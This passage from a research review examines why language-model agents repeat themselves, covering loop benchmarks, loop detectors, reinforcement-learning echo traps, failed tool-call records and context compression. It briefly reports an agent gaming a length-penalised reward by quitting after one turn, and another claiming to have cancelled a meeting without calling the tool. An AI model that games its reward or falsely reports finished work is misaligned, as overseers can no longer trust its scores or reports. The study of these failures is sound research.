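*Circular Reasoning* examines what happens inside a model as it enters a loop. It introduces LoopBench, a set of 700 problems of kinds that tend to cause loops, such as calculating square roots to many decimal places, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and logical paradoxes. The paper distinguishes numerical loops, in which digits repeat, from statement loops, in which sentences repeat.

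Numerical loops affected every kind of model. A long decimal expansion can correctly contain repeated digits, which fill the recent context with a pattern that the model then continues. Statement loops occurred mostly in reasoning models. Among the open models, they appeared in 4% to 45% of reasoning models' responses and fewer than 3% of other models' responses.

To trace how statement loops begin, the study averaged the model's internal activity over each sentence and sorted the sentences into 200 clusters of similar activity. Before a loop, the model began to cycle through the same few clusters, repeating ideas while its wording still varied.

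These loops often followed an impasse, where the model could not solve the problem but kept starting over with words like "But" and "Wait". Just before the repetition started, these words became unusually common and received unusually high attention from the model. Once the repetition began, a different pattern took over. The model's attention is V-shaped, with most of it on the very beginning of the text and the most recent tokens, so copies receive more and more attention as they fill the recent part. This is a plausible explanation for why loops persist, but it rests on observation, as the study did not test whether changing the attention pattern would stop them.

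They did use the early signs to build a warning system. A simple classifier gives each sentence a score xᵢ for how much the model's internal activity resembles that of a loop. The system then keeps a running total,

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r),

where r is the average score in normal reasoning. One odd sentence has little lasting effect, but a run of suspicious ones pushes the total up. The system raises an alarm when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row.

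Across eight models, the detector caught 64% to 76% of statement loops before the text began to repeat, on average 37 to 51 sentences ahead. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal responses. If 5% of responses contained loops, a detection rate of 74% and a false-alarm rate of 24% would mean that only about one alarm in seven was genuine. The alarms might be accurate enough to trigger a check that takes little compute, but stopping the model at every alarm would interrupt far more normal responses than looping ones.

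Unlike Pipis and colleagues, *Circular Reasoning* finds no significant link between looping and either model size or distillation. One distilled 8B model looped in only 15% of responses, about half the rate of Qwen3-8B. Part of the disagreement may come from combining statement loops with numerical loops. In the Qwen3 family, statement loops fell from 10.4% to 4.3% between the 8B and 32B models, as Pipis and colleagues would predict, while numerical loops rose from 18.9% to 26.4%. Learning errors may therefore explain statement loops better than numerical loops.

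### Reinforcement learning and the echo trap

Many agents also go through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. Because the model learns from its own output, a habit that earns rewards early can become so likely that the model rarely tries anything else.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, observed this in small agents, mostly with 0.5 billion parameters. They trained the agents on a gambling game, a box-pushing puzzle, a walk across a slippery frozen lake and an online shopping task. On the simpler tasks, performance often improved at first and then collapsed. In the gambling game, the agent chose between two options, Dragon and Phoenix. Before training, it gave varied reasons for its choice. By step 150, it wrote almost the same sentence every time, saying it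 would pick Dragon but giving no real reason. Wang and colleagues call this pattern the echo trap.

Dragon was the better bet, so the repeated answer was correct. The repetition occurred across separate attempts, not within a single run. This kind of repetition can still lead to loops, because an agent with one fixed response will keep giving it even when it doesn't work. In one frozen-lake example, a 0.5B agent repeated the same plan whatever happened.

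The trap is hard to leave because a common training method has the model attempt the same task several times and scores each attempt against the group's average. If all the attempts are alike and earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the comparison. In one frozen-lake experiment, the spread of rewards dropped sharply at step 40, before the average reward collapsed at step 90. Around the time of the collapse, the training updates suddenly became very large, and recovery was unlikely after that.

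Wang and colleagues' main remedy was to train only on the starting situations where rewards varied most. In the frozen-lake task, keeping 75% of the attempts delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50% prevented it.

An agent can still have this problem when its wording varies. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper, describes "template collapse", in which an agent's reasoning varies between attempts but no longer depends on the task. Entropy, the usual measure of variety, does not detect this because it is calculated for one input at a time. The researchers instead tested whether a piece of reasoning could be matched to the input that produced it, and this predicted performance better than entropy did. Filtering by reward variation helped here too. It raised a 3B model's peak success rate on the box puzzle from 12.9% to 28.9%, although a few other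 combinations of model and task got slightly worse.

Repetition within a run can also disrupt training. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) describes work on "void turns", fragmented or repetitive responses that do nothing for the task. Once an agent produces one, more tend to follow. A method called SimpleTIR makes training more stable by removing from the training data any run that contains a void turn.

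An agent's score can improve while this behaviour gets worse. In *EvoTrainer*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B model to fix software. Between steps 75 and 125, its success rate rose from 29.7% to 33.3%, but its average run grew from about 36 turns to 76. The number of runs that their filter flagged as degenerate rose from 23 at the start of training to 194. They too call this an echo trap, but define it as a run of more than 60 turns that earns no reward for correctness. Some of the flagged runs may therefore have been long and unsuccessful without being repetitive.

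The obvious fix, a penalty for long runs, backfired. Chen and colleagues multiplied the correctness reward by 1 − 0.3 × (turns used / maximum turns), which reduced it by at most 30%. By step 175, the agent was stopping after one turn and solving nothing, yet its average correctness reward had risen from 0.83 to 0.91. This suggests that it was getting partial credit for doing almost nothing. An otherwise similar agent trained without the penalty still used about 40 turns per run and solved roughly a quarter of its tasks.

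## How the record of a failed call can prompt its repetition

When a tool call fails, most harnesses add both the call and its error message to the context and ask the model to continue. The error message should steer the model away from that call. But the context now also contains the call's exact text, and models tend to copy text from their context.

In *Feedback That Backfires*, Esmail Gumaan describes an agent that converted 88 kilometres to miles and then tried to save the result in a file. The call to save the file was badly formed and failed. The agent wrote exactly the same call five times, until it ran out of steps, even though an error message followed every attempt.

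### Corrective gain

Gumaan tests whether a failure record helps by comparing the probability of the failed call before and after the harness adds the record. If C is the context before the attempt, a is the failed call and o is its error message, the corrective gain is

G = log P(a | C) − log P(a | C, a, o).

G is positive when the record makes the failed call less likely, as intended, and negative when the record makes it more likely. The logarithms are natural, so G is measured in nats, and a change of one nat multiplies or divides a probability by about 2.7. If a call's probability rises from 5% to 10% after it fails, G is about −0.69.

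The record could affect the model in two ways, because it contains the wording of the call and also reports that the call failed. To separate these effects, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral observation, "Call recorded.", which reports neither success nor failure. The change in the call's log-probability then splits into two terms:

- The copying term is the change from the original context to one that contains the call and the neutral observation.
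- The meaning term is the further change when the error message replaces the neutral observation.

Together they add up to −G. If a model understands an error message and acts on it, the meaning term should be strongly negative.

### What small models do after a failure

Gumaan tested six instruction-tuned models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The main setting was a simulated office with 12 tools for tasks such as writing files, finding contacts and scheduling events. Gumaan created the failed calls by breaking correct ones in fixed ways, such as dropping an argument or misspelling a tool's name. Gumaan also tested three of the models on program repair, where the failed action was a whole Python function with one bug and the observation was the Python interpreter's real output.

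The corrective gain on tool calls was negative for all six models. It averaged −1.03 nats per token, so each token of the failed call became about 2.8 times as probable. The figure for program repair was also close to one nat per token.

Over a whole tool call, the average rise was 17.38 nats, or a factor of about 35 million. This factor overstates the effect, because any particular wrong call starts out extremely improbable. For a more useful measure, Gumaan compared the failed call with the correct call and two other wrong ones. The failed call's share of the probability among these four rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Greedy decoding would have reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases after the failure and in none before.

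| Model | Failed call's share before | Failed call's share after | Exact greedy repeats after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.14 | 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.12 | 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.01 | 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.05 | 0.48 | 27% |

Nearly all the exact repeats came from the SmolLM2 family. The other models also gave the failed call more probability, but rarely enough to make each of its tokens the most likely one.

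The copying term accounted for 83% of the effect on tool calls. The error message accounted for the rest, making repetition slightly more likely, perhaps because it named the tool and the argument again. In program repair, the error messages pushed the models away from the faulty program, but the copying term was typically about 61 times as large as this effect.

Copying may raise the probability of anything that resembles the context, including the correct call. Gumaan found that the log-probability of the correct call rose by 4.30 nats on average, but that of the failed call rose about four times as much, so the correct call became less likely relative to the failed one.

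Gumaan also varied the failure record for two of the models. Neither shortening the error message nor adding a hint about how to correct the call made a clear difference. Quoting the failed call inside the message, as many programs do, raised the call's log-probability by another 0.71 nats. Compared with one failure in the context, two identical failures raised it by 3.33 nats and three by 4.03. The same self-reinforcement keeps text loops going, and here it occurs even with an error message after every copy. Induction heads are a plausible mechanism, but Gumaan did not examine the models' internals.

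### Remedies and task success

If the wording of the failed call causes most of the effect, the obvious remedy is to leave it out of the record. Gumaan had the harness replace the call with a short description, such as a note that an argument to the calendar tool was badly formatted. This removed 76% of the effect. A bare note that the first attempt had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from removing the call's text, not from how the description was worded.

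A description can still lead an agent to repeat failed actions if it restates them. *Retroformer* (2023) gives an early example, in which a model wrote a reflection on a failed attempt for the agent to use in its next one. The reflection listed the actions that had led to failure as steps to take, and the agent kept repeating them.

Telling the model not to repeat a failed call changed the call's log-probability by only 0.07 nats, which was indistinguishable from zero. The program can instead ban the call during decoding by blocking its last token whenever the model has written all the tokens before it. Blocking the first token would usually block the corrected call too, because the two calls usually start the same way.

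Gumaan tested these remedies in practice on one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, using 24 tasks, greedy decoding and a limit of six steps. The model made its own mistakes in these runs. A run was counted as ending in a loop if the agent repeated an action and used up all its steps.

| Treatment of a failed call | Runs ending in a loop | Failed calls that exactly repeat an earlier one | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
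| Standard record | 29% | 31% | 42% |
| Standard record and "do not repeat" instruction | 17% | 24% | 58% |
| Description in place of the call | 8% | 16% | 33% |
| Standard record and ban at decoding | 12% | 8% | 42% |
| Description and ban | 4% | 7% | 33% |
| Failed attempt deleted | 67% | 80% | 33% |

Deleting the failed attempt led to by far the most exact repeats, 2.6 times as many as the standard record. The deletion restores the context that produced the failed call, so greedy decoding produces the same call again. If the failed call has changed nothing in the environment, the loop is fully absorbing.

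The figures fit this explanation closely. If an agent's second call fails and the agent repeats it through step six, four of its five failed calls, or 80%, are repeats. The shares of solved and looping runs also add up to 100%, as they would if any failed call prevented the agent from succeeding. The result does not carry over to agents that sample at a substantial temperature, because random sampling could produce a different call from the same context.

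The description and the ban both reduced repetition, but neither helped the agent solve more tasks. With the description, it solved two fewer of the 24 tasks, a difference that could be due to chance. (One passage in the paper describes success as rising, but this contradicts its results table.) Besides repeating calls, the agent wrote prose where the harness expected a tool call in 18% of its actions. For example, it announced that it had cancelled a meeting without calling the tool that cancels meetings.

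The ban can also hide repetition without ending it. In the file-saving example, the agent under the ban repeated the faulty call with pieces of the error message added as an extra argument. Gumaan counts these as new calls, so the 8% figure understates how often the agent persisted with a failed approach. With the description, the agent still wrote the same call five times, presumably because the goal and the list of tools led it back to that call even without any text to copy. Combining the two remedies makes sense because the description reduces copying and the ban blocks repeated calls that the model produces without copying.

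A ban needs exceptions, however, because sometimes the right response to a failure is to make the same call again. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) includes a test in which valid calls sometimes time out at random. An agent that never retries will wrongly conclude that the call doesn't work. The strongest models handled these timeouts well, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every test episode with or without them. A harness that banned every failed call would prevent such models from retrying when they should. It would have to ban only calls whose errors are certain to recur, such as calls to a misspelled tool name.

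The agent solved four more tasks with the "do not repeat" instruction, even though the instruction did not clearly reduce exact repetition. Gumaan does not claim to know why, but suggests that it may have made the agent more careful in general.

A reminder may work better when it arrives while an agent is repeating itself. Yang, Liu and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, added a monitor to SWE-agent, a system that fixes software bugs. In one run, the agent issued the same search three times in a row. The monitor added a short reminder to the next observation, and the agent switched to running tests. The study covered 1,350 runs, some with the monitor and some without. Agents that had persisted with an unproductive approach made a substantive change after 61.6% to 90.9% of justified interventions, depending on the setting. Short reminders worked best overall.

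Some of those agents would probably have changed course anyway, so these percentages overstate the effect of the reminders. Yang and colleagues also found that the agents fixed about as many bugs with assistance as without it. As in Gumaan's much smaller test, it was easier to get an agent to change its approach than to choose a correct one.

### The model's own mistakes

Gumaan constructed the failed calls in the main measurement, rather than using the models' own, to test every model on identical cases. Larger models make rarer and harder mistakes, so using their own failures would have given them a different test. The drawback is that the models were unlikely to make these particular calls, and greedy decoding would never have produced them before the failure.

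In a real run with greedy decoding, the failed call was necessarily the model's top choice, so the record could only leave it there or lower its rank. In the 24-task test, the agent repeated the call exactly 80% of the time when the harness restored the original context and 31% of the time when it kept the standard record. For this agent's own mistakes, then, the standard record was much better than no record. It seems to have been worse than a record without the call's text, but that difference could be due to chance.

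So the negative corrective gain shows that the text of a failed call makes the model more likely to write that call again, but not that agents would do better without a record of their failures. Gumaan concludes that the context has to change after a failure, but by something other than adding the failed call.

A record can be more useful when it also shows how the agent recovered. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had already recovered from one error in a run recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of later errors of a different type. This suggests that agents reuse corrections from their own record. Some of the gap may arise because an error type that an agent has already recovered from is likely to be one of the easier types.

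### Evidence from larger models

The effect shrank as models grew. In the SmolLM2 family, the corrective gain was −23.92 nats at 135 million parameters and −13.91 at 1.7 billion. A line fitted to all six models reaches zero at 37.6 billion parameters, but leaving out one model can move that point to anywhere between 20 and 79 billion, so Gumaan rejects the 37.6 billion figure as a prediction. The effect shrank mainly because copying weakened, and there was no sign that larger models made better use of the error messages.

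Nobody has published the same measurement for a large model, but several studies have put mistakes into large models' contexts and looked at what followed. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave a model a table that assigned a number to each of many words. At every turn, the model received one of the words and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong.

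Sinha and colleagues varied the share of wrong answers in a model's history to separate the effect of past mistakes from the effect of a long context. With a fully correct history, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were still almost perfect after 100 turns. As the share of wrong answers rose, even these large models became less accurate, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Showing a model only its most recent turns reduced the problem, while asking it to check its earlier answers gave mixed results.

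Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. This may be the most important limit on Gumaan's result, because most current agents run on models that reason before they act. But the sums are an easy case, since the model can work out each update without relying on anything it did before.

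In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether models repeat the same mistake, which is closer to a loop. They inserted a wrong answer into the conversation as though the model had given it earlier. On spatial reasoning problems, this lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by an average of 37%.

They then gave seven smaller open models four-option science questions, with a wrong answer repeated in the context, and counted how many of the models' wrong answers matched it. About a third would match by chance. For Gemma-2-2B, the share was 45% after two copies of the wrong answer, 94% after five and 98% after ten. It rose with the number of copies in all seven models. Nothing in these conversations indicated that the earlier answers were wrong, whereas an agent normally gets an error message.

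Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, come closer to an agent's situation. They gave 11 reasoning models one or two failed solutions to a problem and told them to check these before writing a new one. The failed solutions came from the three open models that had done best on each task. On four sets of competition mathematics problems, one failed solution had these effects on accuracy:

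| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% to 88% | 88% to 82% | 77% to 78% | 91% to 85% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% to 99% | 94% to 90% | 91% to 88% | 99% to 99% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66% to 44% | 67% to 55% | 49% to 40% | 61% to 49% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52% to 18% | 52% to 19% | 40% to 13% | 59% to 21% |

The two proprietary models lost at most about six points of accuracy, and none on several sets. The small GPT-OSS model lost more than half its accuracy on every set. Each set contains only 10 to 21 problems, so the small changes may be noise, but the difference between these models is clear.

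Cheng and colleagues also labelled the failed solution as wrong and warned the model not to copy its answer, but accuracy still fell substantially on most tasks. To see why, they used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24, because a program can compare the structure of its solutions. The models' solutions resembled the failed attempt more closely when it was in the context than when they started from scratch. This fits Gumaan's finding that a failure message does little to reduce the influence of the failed text. It also means that banning an exact string would leave much of the problem unsolved in reasoning tasks, because the models reuse the approach.

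When Cheng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B first reduce the failed solution to its useful steps, its score on the HMMT 2025 problems also rose, from 21% to 46%. That was still below the 59% it reached without any failed solution.

None of these experiments uses an agent that calls tools, and the evidence from real agent runs is weaker. Sinha and colleagues reviewed existing records of failed runs and judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions that need web research and other tools), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game) resembled self-conditioning. They judged the failures by how they looked, and an agent that repeats a mistake because the task is too hard would look much the same.

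The best-known example from a large model is an agent that played the video game *Pokémon Blue* using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), once the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended toward "favoring repeating actions from its vast history" over making new plans. This problem appeared long before the context reached the model's limit of more than a million tokens.

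The harness already had some protection against this. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) reproduces a description of the harness that includes a summary every 100 turns, an instruction to explore, and a second copy of Gemini that criticised the agent's play every 25 turns. The repetition is consistent with copying from the record, but Google calls the observation anecdotal in its report. Google does not separate the effect of the record's length from that of its content, or state that the repeated actions had failed before.

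### When worse observations help

In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) found that an agent can loop less when its observations are less accurate. Their agent had to open a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts, some of which block others. It had to work out by trial and error which part to move next.

The first experiment used a robot arm controlled by OpenAI's o1. The agent solved the puzzle in 80% of trials with either camera images or an exact description of the parts, but it reached that rate after 11 steps with the images and 15 with the description. It misread the results of about 22% of its actions when using the images, compared with 5% when using the description.

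Zenkri and Brock tested whether the mistakes themselves were helping by running a simulation with GPT-4o in which they reversed some of the reported outcomes. With accurate reports, the agent succeeded in 23.3% of trials. When 40% of the reports were false, it succeeded about 2.85 times as often, or in roughly two-thirds of trials. With still more false reports, it succeeded less often than at 40%.

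Zenkri and Brock found that loops, by contrast, were most common with accurate reports, at about 80%, and fell by about a quarter when 40% of the reports were false. They counted a loop whenever a sequence of three or more actions occurred at least twice in a trial. Their explanation is that a failed move leaves the puzzle unchanged, so an accurate report gives the agent the same observation again and no new reason to try something else, while a false report breaks the pattern.

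The false reports clearly raised the success rate, because the experimenters controlled them. The link to loops is only a correlation, and an agent that solves the puzzle sooner also has less time to repeat a sequence. The agent probably did not reason better, since reports that are wrong 40% of the time give little information about what happened, and reports that are wrong half the time give none. More likely, the noise made the agent try a wider range of moves, which works well on a box with only four parts.

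False outcomes in the lockbox changed the agent's behaviour a great deal, but in Gumaan's tests, changing the observation from failure to success barely affected the chance of repeating the call. One likely reason is that GPT-4o is far larger than Gumaan's models and responds more to the content of observations. If so, repetition in larger agents may be due less to the text of their old actions and more to the fact that their situation has not changed.

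The lockbox loops were not absorbing. Zenkri and Brock note that the agent eventually broke out of them, but often too late to solve the puzzle within its step limit.

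## How agents repeat finished steps when their history is compressed

When a harness replaces older parts of the context with a summary, an agent may repeat a search because nothing it can still see shows that it already has the answer. Keeping a record can also cause repetition, since a failed call left in the context can prompt a small model to write it again.

In *DeLoop*, Chen and colleagues measured this on CodeGym, a benchmark that turns programming problems into tasks an agent solves through tool calls. Their main agent, Qwen3-8B, used greedy decoding. Whenever its history passed about 4,096 tokens, the harness kept the instructions, the task and the six most recent messages, and the model summarised everything in between. The model was prompted to include exact values, results and executed actions in the summary.

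### Which repetitions count

As before, a step counts as a loop if it repeats an earlier call and gets the same observation. The calls can differ in spacing or argument order, but the observations must match exactly.

Chen and colleagues also counted near-duplicates, where the agent uses the same tool with different arguments and either gets an identical observation or has changed the arguments only slightly. With the full history, about three-quarters of tasks contained near-duplicates, and the odds of failure were about a third lower in those tasks. Compression reduced near-duplicates from 46.7% of actions to 34.3%, while exact loops rose from 6.6% to 24.8%. The researchers left near-duplicates out of the rule because they behave like ordinary exploration.

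### More loops after compression

Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs when it had its full history and in 57.3% when the harness summarised old messages. The rate with summaries rose as the harness compressed earlier, from 51.0% with a limit of 8,192 tokens to 64.7% with a limit of 2,048. When the harness dropped old messages without summarising them, the model looped in 65.3% of runs at the 4,096-token limit.

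Compression also increased looping in larger Qwen3 models and in three Gemini models. Compression only happens in longer runs, which loop more anyway, so the Gemini comparison needs some care. On the tasks where compression occurred, Gemini 3.1 Pro looped in 61.9% of runs with summaries and 33.1% without. The increase was much smaller for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, from 40.8% to 47.1%. Llama-3.1-8B looped in about 44% of runs either way.

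Chen and colleagues compared failure rates for six Qwen3 and Gemini models, and all six failed more often in runs with loops than in runs without them. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 48% of runs with loops and 12% of runs without, while Qwen3-8B failed in 85% and 68% respectively. Qwen3-8B's looping runs also took 10.5 more actions on average, 6.5 of them in loops. These are correlations, and a hard task can cause both a long run and a failure.

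### Deleting the record of a call

To test whether missing records cause repetition, Chen and colleagues took 300 histories from 253 tasks. For each history, they sampled the agent's next action eight times with the latest call and its observation in the context, and eight times with both removed. The agent repeated the call in 3.3% of samples when the call and observation were included and 48.8% when they were removed.

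This shows that the record matters, but removing the latest call doesn't closely imitate compression, because the harness always keeps the most recent messages. Removing the call also returns the agent to the context in which it chose that call, so frequent repetition is unsurprising.

A second test used 150 points where the compressed agent had actually looped, and 80 where repeating a call was reasonable because an earlier attempt had returned something different. The researchers rebuilt the context from the original history in several ways and counted how often the agent made the call again:

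| What the context contained | At loops | At reasonable retries |
|---|---|---|
| History before the call first ran | 73.7% | 68.4% |
| The same, with a note that the agent had proposed the call but not run it | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| The same note, with the result the call would return | 29.0% | 20.6% |
| History ending just after the call first ran | 4.9% | 5.6% |
| Full history up to the decision | 16.5% | 51.7% |
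| Full history without the record of the call | 53.3% | 64.8% |

Most of the reduction in repetition came from telling the agent the call's result. A note saying only that the agent had proposed the call had no effect, but adding the result cut repetition by more than half. The full record also helped the agent distinguish loops from useful retries, lowering repetition from 73.7% to 16.5% at loops but only from 68.4% to 51.7% where trying again made sense.

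The effect of a record seems to fade as the run continues, since repetition at loops rose from 4.9% just after the call to 16.5% by the time of the decision. An agent can therefore become more likely to repeat a step even if the harness deletes nothing.

### Why a record can also encourage repetition

In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan found that recording a failed call made small models more likely to write it again, which seems to contradict these results. The main difference is how likely each call was before it was recorded. Gumaan used constructed mistakes that the models would seldom have made themselves. Such calls can hardly become rarer, so the visible effect of copying is an increase. The agent in *DeLoop* had chosen its calls itself and made them again 73.7% of the time from the original context, so recording them could reduce repetition far more.

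The observations also differed. An agent has less reason to repeat a search that returned a server's coordinates than an action that returned an error, because after the error it still needs to save the file or schedule the meeting.

Model size probably matters too. Gumaan's models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, and copying was weaker in the larger ones. Chen and colleagues found little sign of copying at 8 billion parameters. At another 150 looping points, the agent repeated the call in 15.3% of samples when the context contained the original record, 17.6% when it contained a one-line note of the call and its result, and 43.3% when it contained neither. If copying were the main influence, the agent should have repeated the call most often when the context contained the original record.

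The two studies agree on cases where the model makes its own mistakes, since deleting failed attempts also increased repetition in Gumaan's free-running test. A record of a call therefore tends to discourage the call if the model was already likely to make it, but can prompt the call if the model was unlikely to make it. Neither study varied the type of call, the observation and the model size separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

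### When the record is there but the agent repeats the call

Missing records explain only part of the looping. With compression, 25.2% of Qwen3-8B's runs repeated a call that still appeared verbatim in the context, close to the 29.0% loop rate with the full history. In another 32.1% of runs, a summary had replaced every call that the agent repeated. Compression therefore seems to add loops to those the agent would have had anyway.

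Explicit lists of past actions did not remove this second group. Chen and colleagues tried several kinds of summary:

- With a trace of every executed call, the agent looped in 52.0% of runs.
- With warnings about past actions, it looped in 54.0%.
- With a ledger of the actions it had tried, it looped in 62.7%, more than with the standard summary.

When the agent could retrieve earlier steps from a memory, it looped less often, at 42.7%, but still more often than with the full history. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also looped most often with a structured list of past actions, in 64.4% of the runs where compression occurred.

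The researchers conclude that the agent often fails to use a record it has. This fits the loops where the agent repeats calls that are still in view. The conclusion is less certain for the lists, because the same 8B model writes the summary and may omit a result or get it wrong. An accurate short note worked well when the researchers inserted it at the right moment, so the problem may be that the list is poor or that the agent doesn't find the relevant entry in it.

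### Repeating a call to recover its result

The loop rule compares each step with the whole run, including steps that compression has removed. Suppose an agent reads a file, the summary leaves out its contents, and the agent reads it again. If the file has not changed, the second reading counts as a loop, even though it restores information missing from the agent's context. Some of the 32.1% of runs that repeated only summarised calls may have done this, so the rise from 29.0% to 57.3% probably overstates the increase in pointless repetition.

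One compression method, described in *CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026), depends on such repeats. It drops long tool results but keeps a short form of each call, so that the agent can run it again if it needs the result. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, Kimi K2.6 solved 61.4% of tasks with this method and a 16,000-token limit, compared with 55.5% with summaries at the same limit and 59.2% with its full history. The researchers argue that a mostly correct summary can be riskier than an obvious gap, because the model treats the summary as complete and does not check the original files.

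Rereading can still be wasteful. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) examined nine transcripts of coding agents and found 61 cases of rereading, 24 of which involved content from before a compression. Three runs accounted for 55 of the 61 cases, while four had none, although every run had been compressed at least once.

### Repeated compression

A long run may go through many compressions. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that each one starts from the output of the previous one, so it can only lose more of the original history. The agent can recover some of that information by querying its environment, but this takes extra steps.

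In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured what happens in the first few steps after a compression. Their agent ran on MiniMax-M3 in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated phone and web applications. At 590 points where the harness compressed the context, they restored the applications to the same state and let the agent continue for up to five actions, starting from either the uncompressed recent history or the new summary. They ran 4,640 continuations in all.

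At the first action, the agent with the summary was about 11 percentage points more likely to run into an error. It was also 3 points more likely to repeat an earlier call, and this gap widened at the second action. Min and colleagues suggest that the agent first acts on a mistaken understanding of its situation and then repeats earlier work to recover what it knew. They counted every exact repeat, whatever it returned, so some of these calls were probably useful.

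They also measured how much influence recent steps keep after a compression. They sampled 24 next actions from each version of the context and compared them with those from the full history, using total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no overlap. The distance was 0.149 when the harness kept the recent steps in their original form, 0.233 when it folded them into the summary, and 0.289 when it left them out. By this measure, the summary kept about 40% of the original text's influence.

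Compression also made the agent less likely to stop. In samples taken at the points where its runs had ended, the agent ended the task 44.6% of the time with a 2,000-token limit, compared with 66.6% with the full history. An agent that does not stop when it has finished has more opportunities to repeat itself.

Their remedy, TRACE, improves the prompt that tells the model how to summarise. The researchers generated three summaries at each of 12 compression points and scored each summary by how many extra errors and repeated calls followed. They gave another copy of the model the best and worst summary from each point and asked it to write better instructions. It proposed five prompts, and they kept the one with which the agent solved the most tasks on both of two attempts.

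On the test tasks, MiniMax-M3's success rate was 77.1% with TRACE, 71.4% with the best existing compression method, and 85.7% without compression. With the same prompt, Kimi-K2.7-Code solved 84.5% of tasks, slightly more than the 82.7% it solved with the full history. Agents using TRACE also took about as many steps as agents without compression. These results are more encouraging than those for summaries in *DeLoop*, perhaps because larger models write and use summaries better. But the results aren't directly comparable, because Min and colleagues do not report loop rates for the new prompt.

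Summaries may also encourage an agent to continue when it should give up. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) compared summaries with a simpler method that hides old observations but keeps the agent's reasoning and actions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, coding runs averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 with hidden observations. They suggest that summaries obscure signs of failure. However, hiding observations lengthened the runs of Qwen3-32B. Longer runs also do not necessarily contain more loops.

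Compression can even help an agent that is going in circles. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) describes a search agent that had gone through about fifty literary critics in 145 rounds without finding the one it needed. The benchmark tested 12 compressed versions of this history, and with 11 of them, most continuations succeeded. Successful continuations took a median of 14 actions, while the original agent needed another 49. The long history contained little that mattered, and a short list of candidates and open clues was more useful. This is a single case, but it suggests that the effect of compression depends on whether it removes clutter or the record of finished work.

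### Training an agent on its own loops

Chen and colleagues also tried to change the agent itself. Their method, DeLoop, uses the agent's own runs as training material:

1. The agent works on training tasks with compression, and a program flags every looping action.
2. Each looping action becomes a bad example.
3. The first later action in the same run that is neither a loop nor the same call becomes the good example.
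4. Training teaches the model to prefer the good action to the bad one, given the context just before the loop.

In the server example, the repeated search is the bad action and marking the server as visited is the good one. The program needs only the calls and observations, and 82.6% of the pairs came from runs that failed. If the agent never leaves a loop, there is no good action and the program discards the case, so the method learns only from loops that were not absorbing.

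The training uses direct preference optimisation, a standard way of learning from pairs of better and worse answers. If x is the context, y⁺ the good action and y⁻ the bad one, the loss is

L = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))]).

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the good action gains probability relative to the bad one, compared with the original model. The constant β, set to 0.05, controls how strongly the loss responds to that change.

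For Qwen3-8B, the researchers used 8,000 pairs. They trained the larger models on about 2,300 pairs each, taken from those models' own runs:

| Model | Measure | Full history | Summaries | Summaries and DeLoop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Runs with loops | 29.0% | 57.3% | 6.1% |
| | Tasks solved | 31.7% | 25.1% | 25.9% |
| | Steps per task | 12.23 | 15.00 | 4.67 |
| Qwen3-14B | Runs with loops | 33.3% | 42.9% | 12.3% |
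| | Tasks solved | 54.0% | 45.1% | 52.3% |
| | Steps per task | 14.36 | 15.28 | 8.18 |
| Qwen3-32B | Runs with loops | 26.0% | 38.5% | 12.9% |
| | Tasks solved | 46.7% | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| | Steps per task | 12.97 | 13.54 | 8.82 |

Both halves of each pair mattered. When Qwen3-8B only imitated the good actions, it still looped in 37.7% of runs. When the researchers replaced each good action with one from an unrelated pair, the rate was 36.1%.

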